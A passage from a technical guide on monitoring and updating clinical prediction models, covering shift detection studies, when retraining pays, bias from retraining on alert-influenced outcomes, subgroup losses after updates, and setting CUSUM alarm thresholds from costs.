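Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested detection and updating together in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their neural network for sequential data predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

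Their shift detector used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's outputs in two sets of patients. They chose this combination because it worked best on artificial shifts, made by adding random noise to the data or swapping features. They ran the detector daily on a rolling 14-day window, slightly longer than the average hospital stay.

| Change | Did the detector register it? |
|---|---|
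| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly for younger groups |
| Patients arriving from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP and D-dimer tests (for heart failure and blood clots) at one hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
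| COVID-19 pandemic, all patients together | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |
| Patient's sex | No |

The pandemic result supports using short windows, since a longer average can hide a few unusual weeks. The troponin result suggests that the new test barely changed the overall pattern of predictions, but it doesn't show that every patient's prediction stayed as accurate, because the detector uses only the model's outputs. Some of the detected shifts were harmful, such as the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, after which the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

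Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best results came from training on the previous 60 days of data and testing for shifts on 1,000 hospital stays with a p-value limit of 0.01. Training on longer periods made the model lose earlier patterns or overfit.

They report that triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model alone. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. But it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they list, so the 0.44 may be a misprint. They also appear to have tuned the settings on the same 18 months in which they measured the gain, which would make any gain look larger. The study is therefore better evidence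 about which changes a detector registers than about how much updating helps.

### When retraining pays

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) give a more modest estimate in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained a model to predict which patients one Australian hospital would admit, using emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years.

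| | Original data | 2018–2023, unchanged | 2018–2023, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.892 to 0.893 |
| Expected calibration error | 1.2% | 4.7% | 2.6% to 2.8% |
| Average daily error in predicted beds | 0.04 | 7.4 | 4.0 to 4.5 |

The unchanged model ranked patients as well as before, but its probabilities no longer added up to the right number of beds. Recalibration alone might have corrected much of this, but Williams and colleagues tested only retraining. Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. The error in predicted bed numbers also grew over time in the retrained models, perhaps because each retraining used all earlier data and so gave recent changes little weight.

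How much history to use for retraining seems to depend on the cause of the degradation. Sixty days worked best in Toronto, but *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites research on feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone.

Adapting a model with unlabelled recent data is a poor substitute for retraining it on labelled recent data. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested models on data from a Boston hospital's intensive care units. A sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUROC 0.09 lower on patients from 2017–2019, which meant about one more missed case among every 11 patients with sepsis. Methods that adapted models using unlabelled data from recent patients did about as well as ordinary training on the older data.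 Models trained on labelled data from 2017–2019 did better on most tasks.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a question of cost. They found that methods which retrain whenever they detect a shift do so far too often when retraining is expensive. They also prove a limit on how many times retraining can be worthwhile over T periods:

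number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L).

Here α is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained one period apart. If the limit is below 1, the operator shouldn't retrain at all.

Suppose one more month of recent data would prevent at most 100 of the invented classifier's errors a month, at $50 each. The ratio α / L is then the cost of retraining divided by $5,000. Over 12 months, the limit falls below 1 if retraining costs more than 121 × $5,000, or $605,000. The rule is cautious, so retraining may not pay for itself even if it costs less than that.

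### Training on outcomes that the alerts changed

Retraining can do harm if staff have acted on the alerts. If treatment prevents the outcome in half of the invented classifier's 800 true positives, a new model trained on the records will underestimate the untreated risk of such cases by half. If it scores them below the threshold, staff will stop treating them, and the outcomes that treatment had been preventing will occur. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this kind of retraining a naive model replacement.

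I.M. Matters (2023) reports a simulation of this problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of negatives that raise no alert) after one retraining. Even a 9% loss would raise the invented classifier's false alerts from 1,980 to roughly 11,000 a day. Another model's alerts can also lower specificity. A mortality model built after a kidney injury model was in use lost 8% to 15%.

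*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that developers in Scotland faced this problem. When they prepared the fourth version of a national risk score, family doctors could already see the third and might have acted on it.

One remedy is to keep a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the scores. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data from care given without it. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding scores may put those patients at risk once the model is part of normal care. They instead estimate how many outcomes the alerts prevented and add that number to the recorded count. In the invented example, adding 400 prevented positives to the 400 recorded ones restores the true precision of 29%.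 The estimate requires a sound model of how well the treatment works, and operators can't fully test its assumptions.

### Patients who lose from an update

An update can improve overall accuracy while making the classifier much worse for one group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicted, three hours after patients arrived at an emergency department, whether they would be admitted to hospital. They compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results, which only some patients had by then. Both versions flagged the highest-scoring 20% of visits.

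| Admitted patients without laboratory results whom the model flagged | After retraining | After adding laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The update caught more admitted patients overall, and its scores were better calibrated even for patients without test results. But it ranked those patients lower, so a sick patient who was still waiting for a test could drop off the list. Using separate thresholds for patients with and without results reversed most or all of this loss, with almost no harm to performance for the other patients. The operator should therefore compare sensitivity by group before releasing an update, including groups defined by missing data.

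### Setting alarm levels from costs

A more sensitive alarm detects faults sooner but causes more needless investigations. Making false alarms much rarer can add little delay, because the best detectors' delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*).

Suppose the invented classifier's sensitivity halves once a year, each needless investigation costs $5,000, and the operator uses a CUSUM with k = 0.5. The annual cost is

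false alarms per year × $5,000 + days to detection × 400 missed cases × cost per missed case.

The table assumes, as before, that the daily count has a standard deviation of 278.

| Limit h | Days between false alarms | Days to detection | Annual cost at $50 per missed case | Annual cost at $5 per missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 2.8 | $103,000 | $52,000 |
| 3 | 119 | 3.9 | $93,000 | $23,000 |
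| 4 | 340 | 4.9 | $103,000 | $15,000 |
| 5 | 940 | 6.0 | $122,000 | $14,000 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 7.1 | $143,000 | $15,000 |

Each step up in h cuts false alarms to about a third but delays detection by only about a day. The common choice of h = 5 is best if a missed case costs $5, but h = 3 is better if it costs $50. A fuller calculation would include the cost of repairs and of running the chart, as *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) does with a cost formula from 1986. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) disputes that formula for charts that accumulate past data, so simulation is safer.

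Another approach calculates the probability that a change has already happened. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) derives a rule for raising an alarm when this probability passes a threshold, which depends on how harmful a false alarm would be. If the operator expects one fault a year and then sees 2,380 alerts every day, the probability rises from 0.8% on the first day to 8% on the third, 43% on the fifth and 86% on the seventh.

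Different responses can require different probabilities of degradation. A probability of a few per cent can justify rerunning known-answer inputs, which takes almost no effort, while an automatic rollback or pause should require a much higher one. *RESCUE* (2026) found that when a monitor stopped and reset a robot at every alarm, false alarms were acceptable on only about 1% of successful attempts. The monitor's target rate was 5%, and its actual rate was 7.25%.

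### Rehearsing with a known fault

Calculated delays depend on assumptions about real traffic, so the operator should test the monitor on a fault of known size. For the invented classifier, the operator can copy several months of recorded scores, choose a starting day, and from then on move half of the confirmed positives from the high band to the low one. Running the monitor on the altered copy shows how long it takes to raise an alarm. Repeating this from many starting days gives an average delay to compare with the six days in the table for h = 5. The operator can simulate a data fault by blanking out a field in stored inputs and scoring them again.

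Singh used this approach in his tests on census data, recording the number of days with false alarms, the share of shifted days that each detector flagged and the time to the first alarm. All three matter, because a detector that never raises an alarm also raises no false ones. Maximum mean discrepancy almost never raised an alarm in his tests, although Subasri and colleagues had found it the best choice for their hospital model, so an operator can't predict from either result how it will perform on another system.

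The rehearsal should include a harmless change too, such as moving 1,000 negatives from the low band to the middle one. If the monitor raises an alarm, the operator can check whether staff correctly decide to leave the classifier alone.
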